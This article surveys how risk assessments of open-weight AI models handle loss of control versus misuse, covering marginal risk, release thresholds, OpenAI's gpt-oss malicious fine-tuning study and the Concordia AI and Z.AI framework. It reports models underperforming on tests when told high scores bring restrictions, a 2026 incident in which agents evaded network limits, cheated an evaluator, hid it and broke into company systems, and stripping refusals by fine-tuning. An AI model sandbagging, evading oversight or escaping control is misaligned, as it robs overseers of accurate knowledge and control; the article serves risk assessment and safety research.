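# Loss of control in risk assessments of open-weight AI models

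## Open weights, release thresholds and loss of control

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters, called weights, anyone can download, run and modify. Examples are Llama 4, from the American company Meta, and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and lets other people use the model only through a service such as a chatbot. Developers cannot take weights back after publishing them, so companies, governments and researchers try to judge beforehand which models are safe to publish. Some of their assessments cover only misuse, which is harm that a person deliberately causes with a model's help. Others also cover loss of control, in which the AI system itself escapes human control. The two kinds of assessment can lead to different conclusions about the same model.

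### What a downloader gets

An AI model's weights are the very long series of numbers it uses to turn an input, such as a question, into an output. The developer sets them through training, which involves running the model on many examples and adjusting the weights until the outputs serve the chosen objective. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence with an advisory panel from over 30 countries and international organisations. Anyone who downloads the weights gets the trained model without paying for its training, and needs only the hardware to run it.

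Most developers who publish weights don't release their training data or training code, so "open-weight" is a more accurate name for these models than "open source". This matters little for assessing loss of control, because the weights are enough to run a model and to change it.

The usual way to change a model is fine-tuning, or training it further on new data. This takes far less skill, money and computing power than training a model from scratch. A research group can fine-tune a model for a minority language, or a hospital for writing medical notes, on their own machines and without sending private data to anyone. Fine-tuning can also remove safeguards. A company that runs a closed model can train it to refuse dangerous requests, filter its inputs and outputs, watch for suspicious use and close accounts. Of these protections, only the trained refusals come with a downloaded model, and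 further training can undo them. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) pointed out in a 2024 report that users can also get around a closed model's safeguards with clever prompts, or by fine-tuning it through the developer's own service. But the company running the model has a chance to notice and respond.

Publication is also permanent. In 2023 the French company Mistral AI released its model Mixtral 8x7B through BitTorrent, a system in which users' computers pass pieces of a file directly to one another, so no single party can shut the distribution down. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can delete their copies, which deters casual users but does not remove copies that people have already stored or posted elsewhere. Similarly, a developer can publish a repaired version of an open-weight model but cannot make anyone switch to it. Very large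 models are a partial exception because, as NTIA noted, people tend to run them in commercial data centres, where a legal demand to take a model down has more force than it has against a file on a home computer.

### Marginal risk

Hardly anyone proposes to judge a release by all the harm that people might do with the model, since some would manage the same harm without it. Assessors therefore try to estimate the marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose:

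marginal risk = expected harm if the developer releases the weights − expected harm if the developer does not

Expected harm here means the size of each possible harm multiplied by its probability, summed over all possible harms. It is hard to estimate, and the baseline is at least as hard because it depends on what would exist if the weights stayed private.

Suppose a developer has a model that is good at finding flaws in software, and analysts expect 10 serious cyberattacks a year if the developer releases the weights. The developer's rule is to withhold any model whose release would add more than 3 such attacks a year.

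| What attackers have if the weights stay private | Expected attacks without release | Marginal risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search engines and ordinary hacking tools | 2 | 8 | Withhold |
| The same model as a monitored closed service | 5 | 5 | Withhold |
| A rival's open-weight model of nearly equal skill | 9 | 1 | Publish |

The model and the harm that follows its release are the same in every row. NTIA combined all of these comparisons, counting a risk as marginal only where open weights add something beyond closed models, other technologies (including smaller AI models) and the weights already in circulation. In the example, that rule gives the smallest figure, 1, so the developer publishes.

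Strictly, the definition sets the baseline as the world that would actually follow a decision to withhold the model, and that world probably contains some of everything in the table. The baseline also changes with time. Bengio and colleagues estimate that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by less than a year, so withholding a model may delay a harm more than prevent it. An assessor also cannot assume that private weights will stay private. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers.

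Measuring each release against the one before also allows small increases in risk to add up. If ten developers publish slightly better models one after another, and each model adds one attack a year to the previous total, every release passes the rule even though the total has risen by ten attacks a year. Bengio and colleagues warn of this compounding, and NTIA similarly cautioned that the existence of one unsafe model does not make it wise to distribute another. An assessor could instead fix the baseline at some past date, but this would mean refusing some releases that change very little on their own.

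Evidence on how much risk a release adds is thin. Researchers mostly study models that are already out, so they learn how much risk a release added only after it can no longer be reversed. A figure like "3 attacks a year" is therefore much more precise than anything an actual assessor could defend.

### How a test becomes a release decision

A release threshold is the level of capability or risk above which, according to an assessment, a developer should not publish a model's weights. Most thresholds use capability as a stand-in for expected harm, which nobody can observe in advance. To set one, assessors pick a harm, such as an attack with a biological weapon, and work out what currently stops people from causing it, which might be a lack of laboratory know-how. They then design a test of whether the model supplies what is missing. In an uplift study, for instance, one group attempts a task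 with the model's help and another with only the internet, and the difference between the groups' results measures the model's contribution. Finally, the assessors specify which result would be too high and what the developer must do if the model reaches it. Bengio and colleagues describe this pairing of a result with a required response as an if-then commitment, and several large developers have adopted such commitments.

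Tests of an open-weight model have to cover what a determined downloader could turn it into, as well as the version the developer ships. Some assessors therefore carry out malicious fine-tuning themselves. They strip the safeguards, train the model to be better at the dangerous task, and test the result. OpenAI did this before it published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, and reported that the altered versions stayed below its threshold for high capability. A model that fails such a test might still be acceptable as a closed service, where the filters and monitoring remain in place. A developer can therefore sensibly set a lower threshold for publishing weights than for selling access. It can also choose staged release, giving access to successively larger groups before, or instead of, publishing the weights.

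Tests can also underestimate a model's capabilities. In some experiments, models scored worse on capability tests after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions, and leading models now often recognise when they are being tested. Evaluators may also miss dangerous behaviour because they have too little time or access. Developers cannot correct such a mistake by withdrawing an open-weight model, as they could with a closed one. This is a reason to set the release threshold some way below the level at which assessors expect serious harm.

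### What counts as loss of control

Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as a situation in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate "outside of anyone's control" and people could regain control only at extreme cost or not at all. Releasing a model's weights is not by itself loss of control in this sense, because a downloader who runs the model and can switch it off still controls it, even though the developer no longer does. Bengio and colleagues also set aside "passive" loss of control, in which people gradually lose control by handing over too many decisions to AI, without any AI system resisting them.

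Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reviewed the literature and found no agreed definition of loss of control. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, for example, does not require the loss to be irreversible. Stix and colleagues proposed sorting cases by severity and by how hard it is to stop the harm, into three degrees: deviations that people contain fairly easily, bounded loss of control that people can contain only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost, and a strict form that ends in human extinction. The definition used here covers the strict form and the costlier bounded cases.

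Bengio and colleagues name three conditions that would all have to hold.

Loss of control would require a system capable enough to hide its behaviour from its overseers, carry out long plans without help, and keep running when others try to stop it. Relevant abilities include autonomous replication, which means obtaining resources and keeping copies of itself running without human help. Experts disagree on which combination of abilities would be enough.

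*A tendency to use that capability harmfully.* The usual worry is misalignment, a tendency to act against the intentions of developers, users or society. It can arise by accident. In one experiment, researchers trained a game-playing agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned a goal that matched the intended one only under training conditions. In another experiment, training with human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were right, but no better at answering correctly.

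Whether a deployment environment gives an AI system the opportunity to cause a loss of control depends on how important the surrounding systems are, what the AI system can reach, and what it has permission to do. For example, an agent with a cloud computing account can start new machines and copy files to them, which a customer service chatbot ordinarily cannot do.

Loss of control requires all three conditions at once, so anyone who thinks one of them very unlikely will also think loss of control very unlikely. This explains much of the disagreement among experts. Some expect that AI systems will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time, while others consider even human extinction plausible.

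In February 2026 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems posed no immediate risk of this kind, but events since then have made that judgement look dated. According to *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a brief by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and evaluations got around network restrictions between May and July 2026, passed messages between runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, and broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face. No human directed the individual steps. The UN General Assembly established the panel, which has 40 experts. Bengio, who co-chairs it and also chaired the February report, said in the press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) that all three conditions had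 come together in a real system. The panel uses a broader definition of loss of control, which requires only that people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. The incident does not meet the narrower definition, because people did stop it, and the panel does not predict severe loss of control.

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object that the panel treated a failure of corporate oversight as a failure of the model. The three conditions allow for both failures, because the conduct was the agents' own but OpenAI supplied the environment. The objection does affect the remedy, since a company can tighten controls in an environment it runs itself, but not in those where other people run a model they have downloaded.

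### Where misuse and loss of control overlap

An AI system's tendency to act harmfully can come from a person's instructions as well as from a flaw in training. Bengio and colleagues mention people with malicious aims, people who believe that humans should have less control over AI, and people so attached to an AI system that they want to free it from restrictions on ethical grounds. It is very uncertain how many such people there are and whether they could direct a future system to act harmfully. If one of them succeeded, their deliberate act would result in a system that nobody, including them, could stop.

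Some cases involve both misuse and loss of control. A criminal might set an AI agent to break into computers and spread, intending to keep control of it, and then find that it no longer responds. The Morris worm, a self-spreading program released in 1988, disrupted far more of the early internet than its author seems to have intended. An assessment that covers only misuse may include the break-ins but miss everything that happens after the criminal loses control of the agent. An assessment that covers both has to avoid counting the same damage twice.

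With that precaution, the marginal risk of a release is the misuse it adds plus the loss of control it adds. Suppose releasing a model would add 2 units of expected harm through misuse, against a limit of 3. An assessor who counts only misuse would release it. If release also adds 2 units of expected harm from loss of control, the total is 4 and the weights should stay private. If it adds none, the decision to release doesn't change. If release instead reduces expected harm from loss of control by 1 unit, a model with somewhat more misuse risk could also be released within the limit. All three cases are arithmetically possible, so how counting loss of control changes the release threshold has to be settled by arguments and evidence.

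## Assessments that judge release by misuse alone

Several influential assessments of open-weight models consider only misuse or address loss of control only in a footnote. There is a good case for this approach, because assessors can say who would cause harm through misuse and how. For example, evaluators can ask a model about each stage of developing and using a biological weapon, from the first idea to the release of the agent, and compare its answers with those of trained biologists. They can also find out what an attacker can already do with a search engine, and what police, software companies and laboratory suppliers do to stop attacks.

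Assessors have much less basis for estimating the risk of loss of control than the risk of misuse. Nobody has observed a severe case, no human expert's score could serve as a benchmark, and researchers disagree about which abilities a system would need. Any number an assessor chose would largely be a guess, and guessing 2 units instead of 0 could keep a useful model from the public. On this view, it is better to count the harms for which there is evidence and add others when evidence arrives.

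### A six-step method

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) turned this approach into a procedure. Its 25 authors came from universities, civil society groups and companies that publish or host open-weight models, including Meta and Hugging Face. They adapted threat modelling from computer security, in which analysts describe an attacker before they judge a defence. The table shows their six steps and how they applied them to two harms.

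| Step | Automated search for software flaws | Sexual images of real people, altered without consent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources | Lone hackers, small groups and state-backed attackers look for flaws to exploit | Individuals and online groups make images of people they know or of public figures |
| 2. Describe the existing risk without open-weight models | Attackers have long used automated tools to find flaws | Photoshop and face-swapping tools already make such images, and one Telegram bot produced over 100,000 |
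| 3. Describe the existing defences | Organisations layer their security and pay people who report flaws | Platforms can take images down, but the software is already widespread |
| 4. Look for evidence of marginal risk | No known case of attackers succeeding with an open-weight model | Many real incidents, and fine-tuned models let non-experts target a particular person |
| 5. Judge how easily people could defend against the new risk | Fairly easily, since defenders can use the same models and know their own systems better | With difficulty, since the models run on a phone or laptop |
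| 6. State uncertainties and assumptions | Defenders keep their better access to tools, and AI does not give attackers a large new advantage | People will go on misusing models that are already out, whatever safeguards later ones have |

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low for finding software flaws and considerable for making non-consensual intimate images. In both cases, released models can't be recalled and are easy to fine-tune, so the difference comes from the tools attackers already had and how defenders could respond.

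Kapoor and colleagues also used the steps to grade seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse: spear-phishing (scam messages written for a particular victim), cyberattacks, disinformation, biological weapons, voice-cloning scams, intimate images made without consent, and child sexual abuse material. Six left at least one step incomplete. The researchers concluded that these studies could not by themselves show that open-weight models had increased the risk, though they did not call the studies mistaken. Comparison with a baseline has since become common advice, and Concordia AI and Z.AI repeat it in their *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026).

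Kapoor and colleagues mention loss of control in only one sentence, in a footnote. It notes that some people link open-weight models to human extinction through "speculative AI takeover scenarios", and says that the paper does not consider these, without giving a further reason. They acknowledge other limits of their method, which does not weigh the benefits of a release against its risks and cannot cover "unknown unknowns", or risks that nobody has thought of. People have described loss of control in some detail, so it is not an unknown unknown. It is difficult to assess with this method because it may involve no malicious actor to identify in step 1.

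### The US government's 2024 report

NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (July 2024) uses the same idea of marginal risk throughout. President Biden had ordered the report in October 2023, and NTIA received 332 public comments while preparing it. The agency considered three policies: restricting the publication of weights, monitoring the risks while preparing to respond, and accepting or promoting openness.

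It chose monitoring. The evidence, NTIA concluded, did not show that restrictions were warranted, and did not show that they never would be. The government should therefore leave publication free for the time being and do three things:

1. Collect evidence, through research, audits and "leading indicators" of danger. One such indicator is what the best closed models can do, since open-weight models tend to catch up.
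2. Compare the indicators with thresholds that officials have set beforehand.
3. Act when a model crosses a threshold, by restricting access or in some milder way.

NTIA admitted that the government did not yet have the capacity to monitor or respond to many of these risks. Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and his administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 made it federal policy to encourage open-weight models.

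Biden's order had raised loss of control as a concern. It defined the models that NTIA had to study by three dangerous abilities: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. NTIA's discussion of public safety covers weapons and cyberattacks. Evading human control appears in a footnote to NTIA's *Glossary*, where it is described as an "as-yet speculative risk".

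In the footnote, NTIA argued that loss of control would probably require abilities that no known system had and wider permissions than people then gave AI systems. AI agents could play Minecraft but were too unreliable for most open-ended work in the real world. NTIA also recognised that open weights might matter because people who download a model can give it more permissions and run it in settings its developer never intended. The agency thought it was too early to say more.

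Calling loss of control "speculative" does not distinguish it very well from the risks that NTIA did discuss. The agency examined the risk of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons at some length, even though it found that no existing model gave would-be makers of such weapons more help than the internet did. It also included harms that require no malicious person, such as false statements that models make by mistake and discriminatory outputs that no one intends. Loss of control differed from these risks because AI agents were weak in 2024, but the break-ins at OpenAI and Hugging Face in 2026 suggest that this difference has largely disappeared.

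NTIA's plan would be easy to extend. Officials who already track how far open-weight models trail closed ones in biology could also track the length of tasks that agents complete unaided and set a threshold for that length.

### OpenAI's attack on its own model

A misuse assessment informed OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes an attempt to make the larger of the two gpt-oss models as dangerous as possible. The researchers assumed an attacker with strong technical skills, good training software, the ability to gather specialised data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. This attacker could do a lot of further training on a finished model but could not train a comparable one from scratch.

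The team first trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests, using reinforcement learning that rewarded answers that complied. Refusals fell to almost zero, and the model kept its general abilities.

For biology, they then trained the model to browse the web while answering questions, and gave it several specialist datasets. In early experiments, the model had lagged furthest behind experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, so the team made extra practice material by having another OpenAI model, o3, insert errors into procedures from the internet.

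The team tested cybersecurity with 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which a player breaks into a practice system to find hidden text. The model had a command line, hacking tools and a browser, and the team blocked websites that contained solutions.

Wallace and colleagues compared the results with three open-weight models from Chinese companies (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already judged to be below its "High" capability level. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The table combines the team's results with those in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which describes the models' abilities and safety. The two sets of scores differ slightly because the team tested a near-final version.

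| Test | Expert benchmark | Result for the maliciously fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Written questions on creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above the experts; the released version scored 0 because it refused to answer |
| Multiple-choice questions on hands-on laboratory knowledge | 80% | Below the experts and about level with o3 |
| Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | 54% | Below the experts and o3 |
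| Finding errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% | Below the experts and o3, but clearly above the other open-weight models |
| Four biology tests run with the non-profit SecureBio | Varies | Similar to o3 on average, and about 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Professional-level capture the flag | Not measured | 3 points below o3 |
| Attacks on five simulated networks | Not measured | 0% without hints, as for every model tested |

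The gains in biology came partly from better skills and partly from the removal of refusals. The cyber training achieved very little. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve three quarters of them. An attacker privately searching published code for flaws might manage that many attempts, but making them on a live network would probably expose the attacker.

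Most of the model's failures on the cyber tests came from mismanaging its time, mishandling its tools and abandoning promising approaches too early, and had little to do with hacking skill. The same weaknesses would hold back a system operating outside anyone's control, so the cyber tests also measured autonomy to some extent. A model that fails them for these reasons is also unlikely to escape control.

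OpenAI published the weights after its internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the altered versions did not reach High capability. The marginal risk also looked small, though Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that the release might slightly increase the biological capabilities already available.

OpenAI started with DeepSeek R1-0528 as its main open-weight comparison. Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out during the work, and both were competitive with the altered gpt-oss in biology, which reduced the marginal risk of releasing it. The comparison probably still overstated the risk of gpt-oss relative to the rival models, because the team did not maliciously fine-tune them. Wallace and colleagues also warned against relying on marginal risk alone, because small increases can add up.

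Outside experts from SecureBio and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method before the release, as did the computer scientist Daniel Kang. The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they considered most urgent.

Biology and cybersecurity are two of the three categories of severe risk that OpenAI tracks. The third, AI self-improvement, is the closest to loss of control, because AI systems that do AI research might advance faster than people can oversee them. A model reaches the High level in this category if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant would.

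OpenAI did not fine-tune gpt-oss to be better at AI research. It made maliciously fine-tuned versions only for the two categories in which it saw a plausible chance of reaching High. The model card doesn't specify which version OpenAI tested for self-improvement, but Wallace and colleagues report that it tested both the released version and the one without refusals. Both fell clearly short of High. In a test of reproducing code changes made by OpenAI staff, the gpt-oss models scored two points below o4-mini, a small closed model.

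Wallace and colleagues gave two reasons for going no further. The model was far from the High threshold, and its original training had already included many software and research tasks, so more training of the same kind would probably add little. The cyber results support the second reason, since extra training barely helped there. But both reasons are specific to one model in 2025, and they would not justify skipping the same step for a model close to the threshold.

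Removing refusals also reveals little about loss of control. It shows what a model will do when a person asks for something dangerous, but the worry about misalignment is that a model will do something dangerous without being asked. OpenAI did take one relevant precaution with gpt-oss. It did not penalise the model for "bad thoughts" in its written reasoning, because its earlier research had found that doing so can teach a model to hide them and misbehave anyway. This was meant to let people who run gpt-oss check its reasoning for warning signs, if they choose to.

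### Describing the attacker

Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, tries to make assessments of this kind more exact. The work, a master's project at Tsinghua University, starts from the complaint that evaluators often leave their assumptions about the attacker vague, which makes their results hard to interpret or compare. Zhang proposes describing every attacker by six attributes:

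- technical sophistication
- prior knowledge of the field, such as virology
- organisational capacity
- operational infrastructure
- financial capacity
- time horizon

Each attribute has several levels, which Zhang bases on research into terrorism, biological weapons and cybersecurity. Evaluators would fix the profile before running any tests, much as medical researchers register their analysis plan before a trial. Zhang considers this most urgent for open-weight models because their release is permanent.

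The gpt-oss study shows what such a profile could add. Wallace and colleagues stated their attacker's technical skill and budget but gave no time horizon. They also had two different people in mind, an expert with a large budget who fine-tunes the model and a novice whose abilities define the High threshold in biology. If an expert group fine-tunes the model and posts the result online, novices everywhere can use it, but very few novices will succeed if each has to do the fine-tuning alone. Separate profiles for these two very different risks would make clear which one the evaluators had tested.

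Zhang limits the taxonomy to cyberattacks and to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons because these are the threats flagged most prominently in the literature. Testing has limits even for these threats. Zhang quotes machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". That month, Anthropic reported that, despite extensive evaluations, it could not confidently rule out that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could help moderately resourced state weapons programmes.

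Zhang also cites an early poll in which experts leaned towards thinking that AI favours cyberattackers, at least in the short term. This casts doubt on the assumption behind the low risk that Kapoor and colleagues found for software flaws. Misuse is still easier to test than loss of control, but by less than the case for counting only misuse implies.

### Fearing loss of control, arguing from weapons

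An assessor can take loss of control very seriously and still judge open weights mainly by misuse. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) do roughly this in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They describe several routes to loss of control. Societies could become too dependent on AI to switch it off, one person could deliberately unleash a powerful agent, or AI systems could take over AI research and improve one another faster than anyone can follow. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect people to lose control by default if that last process runs at full speed.

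Hendrycks and colleagues argue mostly about weapons when they discuss open weights. Advocates of releasing American models openly maintain that AI helps defenders more than attackers. Hendrycks and colleagues answer that this is wrong in the cases that matter most. An engineered virus copies itself while scientists are still looking for a treatment. Web browsers get frequent security updates, but power grids and water systems often run old software for years because operators cannot interrupt the service or the software's developer has closed. Hendrycks and colleagues would spread technologies that favour defence and restrict those that favour attack and could cause a catastrophe. They therefore call for restricting access to AI systems that can engineer weapons of mass destruction.

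This division makes sense within their strategy. Runaway AI research would take place in a few enormous data centres, and they expect rival states to deter it by threatening sabotage. Terrorists are harder to deter, so states have to keep dangerous chips, weights and capabilities away from them. Open weights mostly raise the problem of terrorist access.

Hendrycks and colleagues write that a single individual with a "capable, unsafeguarded AI agent" could cause a loss of control, and publishing a capable model's weights would give everyone what they need to build such an agent. In their main example, though, the agent makes biological weapons and spreads them with hacked robots. A model that could do this would already be too dangerous to publish under the weapons rule, so counting loss of control would not change the threshold. It would change the threshold for an agent that could steal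 money and keep copies of itself running in scattered data centres, but could not engineer a weapon. Hendrycks and colleagues also describe those tactics, and compare them with North Korea's thefts of cryptocurrency.

### Harm without an attacker

The obvious objection to all these methods is that they start from a human attacker and so leave out harm that a model causes without being asked to. Suppose that after a release, 200 people try to use the model for cyberattacks and 5% succeed, for a total of 10 attacks. Meanwhile, a million copies are doing ordinary work, and one in 100,000 breaks into another company's computers in the course of its task, which adds 10 break-ins that nobody intended. An assessor who counts only successful attackers would report 10 incidents when there were 20.

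Part of this gap is easy to close. Someone who tells an agent to survive and spread is an attacker like any other, so evaluators can assess that case with Kapoor and colleagues' six steps. The existing risk includes computer worms, and existing defences include cloud companies closing suspicious accounts. To look for marginal risk, evaluators could fine-tune the model for autonomous replication and measure how long it keeps copies of itself running. Autonomous replication was not among Kapoor and colleagues' seven kinds of misuse or part of OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning, but either method could include it.

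A defender of misuse-only assessment can also argue that a system needs dangerous abilities to do serious damage, whether or not a person directs it. If malicious fine-tuning cannot turn a model into a competent hacker, the model is unlikely to become one by accident. This argument is strong in the case of gpt-oss, which fell short of that level in absolute terms. It is much weaker when a model passes only because rival models are equally good at hacking. That comparison shows that human attackers gain little from the release, but the new model might still be more prone than its rivals to break into systems unprompted.

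Some defences work only on people. Criminal penalties deter a hacker, and rewards for reporting flaws give hackers a better way to earn money. Neither has any obvious effect on an AI system acting without instructions. An assessor who assumes these defences are fully effective will underestimate the harm from such a system, even if the estimate for misuse is right.

The hardest part of assessing loss of control is estimating how often a model would act harmfully without a person directing it. Assessors of misuse can assume that somebody will try to cause harm. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. There is no comparable record for AI systems acting on their own, and fine-tuning may change a tendency measured in the released version.

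Assessors could deal with this as Wallace and colleagues dealt with refusals, by assuming the worst and testing what the model can then do. They would test whether a model could copy itself to other machines and keep those copies running if it tried, without having to estimate how likely it is to try. A developer who used this test might have to withhold a highly autonomous model even if it gave no help with weapons.

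## The argument that open release does not add to loss-of-control risk

An assessor can worry about loss of control and still leave it out of a decision about publishing a model's weights. If publishing them does not make loss of control more likely or more severe, then loss of control does not add to the marginal risk of publishing, however serious the danger is.

Concordia AI and Z.AI take this position in their *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* of November 2026. Concordia AI is a social enterprise in Beijing that works on AI safety. Z.AI grew out of Tsinghua University and publishes the GLM series of open-weight models, so it regularly makes the kind of decision that the framework gives guidance on.

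The framework from Concordia AI and Z.AI covers misuse and accidents but leaves out loss of control and "systemic" risks (those that come from the spread of AI through society more than from the abilities of any one model). The two organizations say they omitted both because they see "no substantial evidence" that open release makes these risks worse than closed release does. They promise to add both to the framework if future evidence shows that it does.

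This position differs from NTIA's in 2024, when the agency called evading human control speculative. Concordia AI treats loss of control as a serious problem for AI in general. In July 2026, it published the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0* with Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, which sets limits for loss of control. Concordia AI also runs a platform that monitors the risks of leading models. In May 2026, its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, announced the platform's latest results under a headline saying that safeguards against misuse were improving while loss-of-control safety "stagnates".

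The claim about evidence is also weaker than it may appear, because Concordia AI and Z.AI are reporting a gap in the evidence. They cite no study that looked for an effect of openness on loss of control and failed to find one. The claim is at least compatible with the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into parts of two companies' systems, because the incident began in a developer's own training and testing environment and did not depend on anyone downloading weights.

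AI45Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, an overview of the versions before 2.0, separates accidents from loss of control by cause. Accidents come from human error or a model's misjudgement, and loss of control comes from a model's tendency to undermine control. The framework lists as accidents some harms that other assessors might count as loss of control. For example, fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training even when the person doing it means no harm, and a flaw in a popular open-weight model, such as an ability to game monitoring, can spread to every product built on it. Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a model on its own records and unknowingly weakens the safety training. If the model then recommends the wrong dose, that is an accident. If it switches off the logs staff use to supervise it, that looks more like the beginning of loss of control, even though the same fine-tuning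 led to both.

### How openness moves the threshold

Concordia AI and Z.AI take their basic limits from Framework 2.0. A red line is an unacceptable outcome, and a yellow line is an early warning sign that calls for stronger measures. They then consider four factors in deciding how much safety margin an open-weight model needs.

The first is the *deployment environment*, meaning where and under what rules a model runs. Anyone can put an open-weight model into a medical system or a personal project, in any country, and the developer may never know. The same ability is therefore more likely to cause harm that nobody stops, so Concordia AI and Z.AI want a lower threshold for open-weight models. They add that closed models should have the higher threshold only if the companies running them have effective internal governance.

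A *threat source* is whoever or whatever sets the harm off. It could be a malicious user, an operator's mistake or misalignment in the model itself. Concordia AI and Z.AI sort the people who might use a model into four levels:

- ordinary users, who rely on published tricks and ready-made tools
- skilled developers, who can fine-tune a model on a single machine
- professional teams, who can retrain the whole model and build agents around it
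- well-resourced actors, with money, data and computing power comparable to the developer's

A company can choose which of these people can use a closed service. Publishing the weights gives everyone access and also lowers the bar. But many more people can look for problems in an open-weight model, and Concordia AI and Z.AI think the bar might rise over time if those people report the problems they find.

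*Enabling capability* is a model's ability to contribute to a particular harm. Assessors can judge a closed model in the form customers use, but they have to judge an open-weight model by what it could do after malicious fine-tuning.

Suppose evaluators score models from 0 to 100 on finding software flaws and consider 60 dangerous. A model scores 45 as shipped and 65 after an attacker has retrained it, so it passes as a closed service but fails as an open-weight model. Evaluators who can test only the shipped version could allow for the missing 20 points by lowering the bar for open release to 40, and the model would again fail. Concordia AI and Z.AI recommend both testing altered versions and setting a lower bar for the shipped version. A developer who applied the bar of 40 to the altered version's score would count the same 20 points twice. Some reduction in the bar may still be justified,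 since nobody monitors the altered version once it is in circulation, but the justification would have to rest on the environment and the threat sources.

*Societal resilience*, a society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm, can make it harder for a model to cause serious harm. For example, a model that is good at biology does less damage if companies that make DNA to order check every request for dangerous sequences. Open release can add to resilience, because defenders can adapt a model and run it on their own machines without depending on a few companies. Concordia AI and Z.AI accept that open release lowers the overall risk in this way only if defences spread faster than attackers gain from the same models.

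A model crosses the threshold when the first three parts together exceed what society can absorb. The framework gives no formula for judging this and sets no separate limit for each part. The advantage is that the threshold can move as defences improve, so a model that is too dangerous to publish this year might be acceptable next year. But two developers could apply the framework honestly to the same model and disagree, as Concordia AI and Z.AI expect, and an outsider would struggle to show that either had applied it wrongly.

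### Green, yellow and red

Once assessors have judged the risk, they place the model in one of three zones.

| Zone | When it applies | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The risk is broadly acceptable, including from versions that other people have stripped of safeguards | Publishes the weights with documentation, and follows feedback about their effects |
| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only if the developer and hosting sites take further measures | Limits or stages the release, for example by giving access to vetted researchers, approving individual downloads, or offering a hosted service while evaluation continues |
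| Red | The model crosses a red line | Suspends or postpones the release until it has evaluated the model again |

Open and closed models differ most in the yellow zone. Under Framework 2.0, a developer can handle a yellow-zone model by checking users' identities, filtering inputs and outputs, and overseeing where the model runs. None of these measures works once the weights are published. Safety training remains in the model, but a small number of harmful examples can undo it, and an attacker can prompt the model to write those examples. A yellow-zone developer's main decision is therefore how to give access and to whom.

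Developers can also filter hazardous material out of the data before training. Concordia AI and Z.AI regard this as one of the most durable defences available, because a downloader cannot reactivate something the model never learned. They acknowledge that it fails if someone supplies the missing information later, for instance through a search tool. Filtering suits weapons knowledge much better than autonomy. A developer can leave out virology papers and still have a useful model, but the ability to carry out long tasks is a large part of what makes an agent useful. If loss-of-control risk put a model in the yellow zone, its developer would therefore have fewer ways to bring it back to green.

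A model can also turn out to belong in the red zone after its release. Hosting sites and the companies that build on the model are then largely responsible for the response.

### The staged release of GLM-5.3

Z.AI had staged a release three months before the framework came out, and the framework uses it as an example. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company said on 14 August that it would hold back the weights of its new model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. It would use the time to test and strengthen its safety controls, and only selected security partners would have access at first.

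Z.AI had trained GLM-5.3 to find flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments, but the company wrote in its model card, *GLM-5.3* (2026), that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected". GLM-5.3 has the same base model as its predecessor, GLM-5.2. Post-training, the training that developers do after a model's initial training, produced all the improvement and more than doubled the model's results on tests of exploiting flaws.

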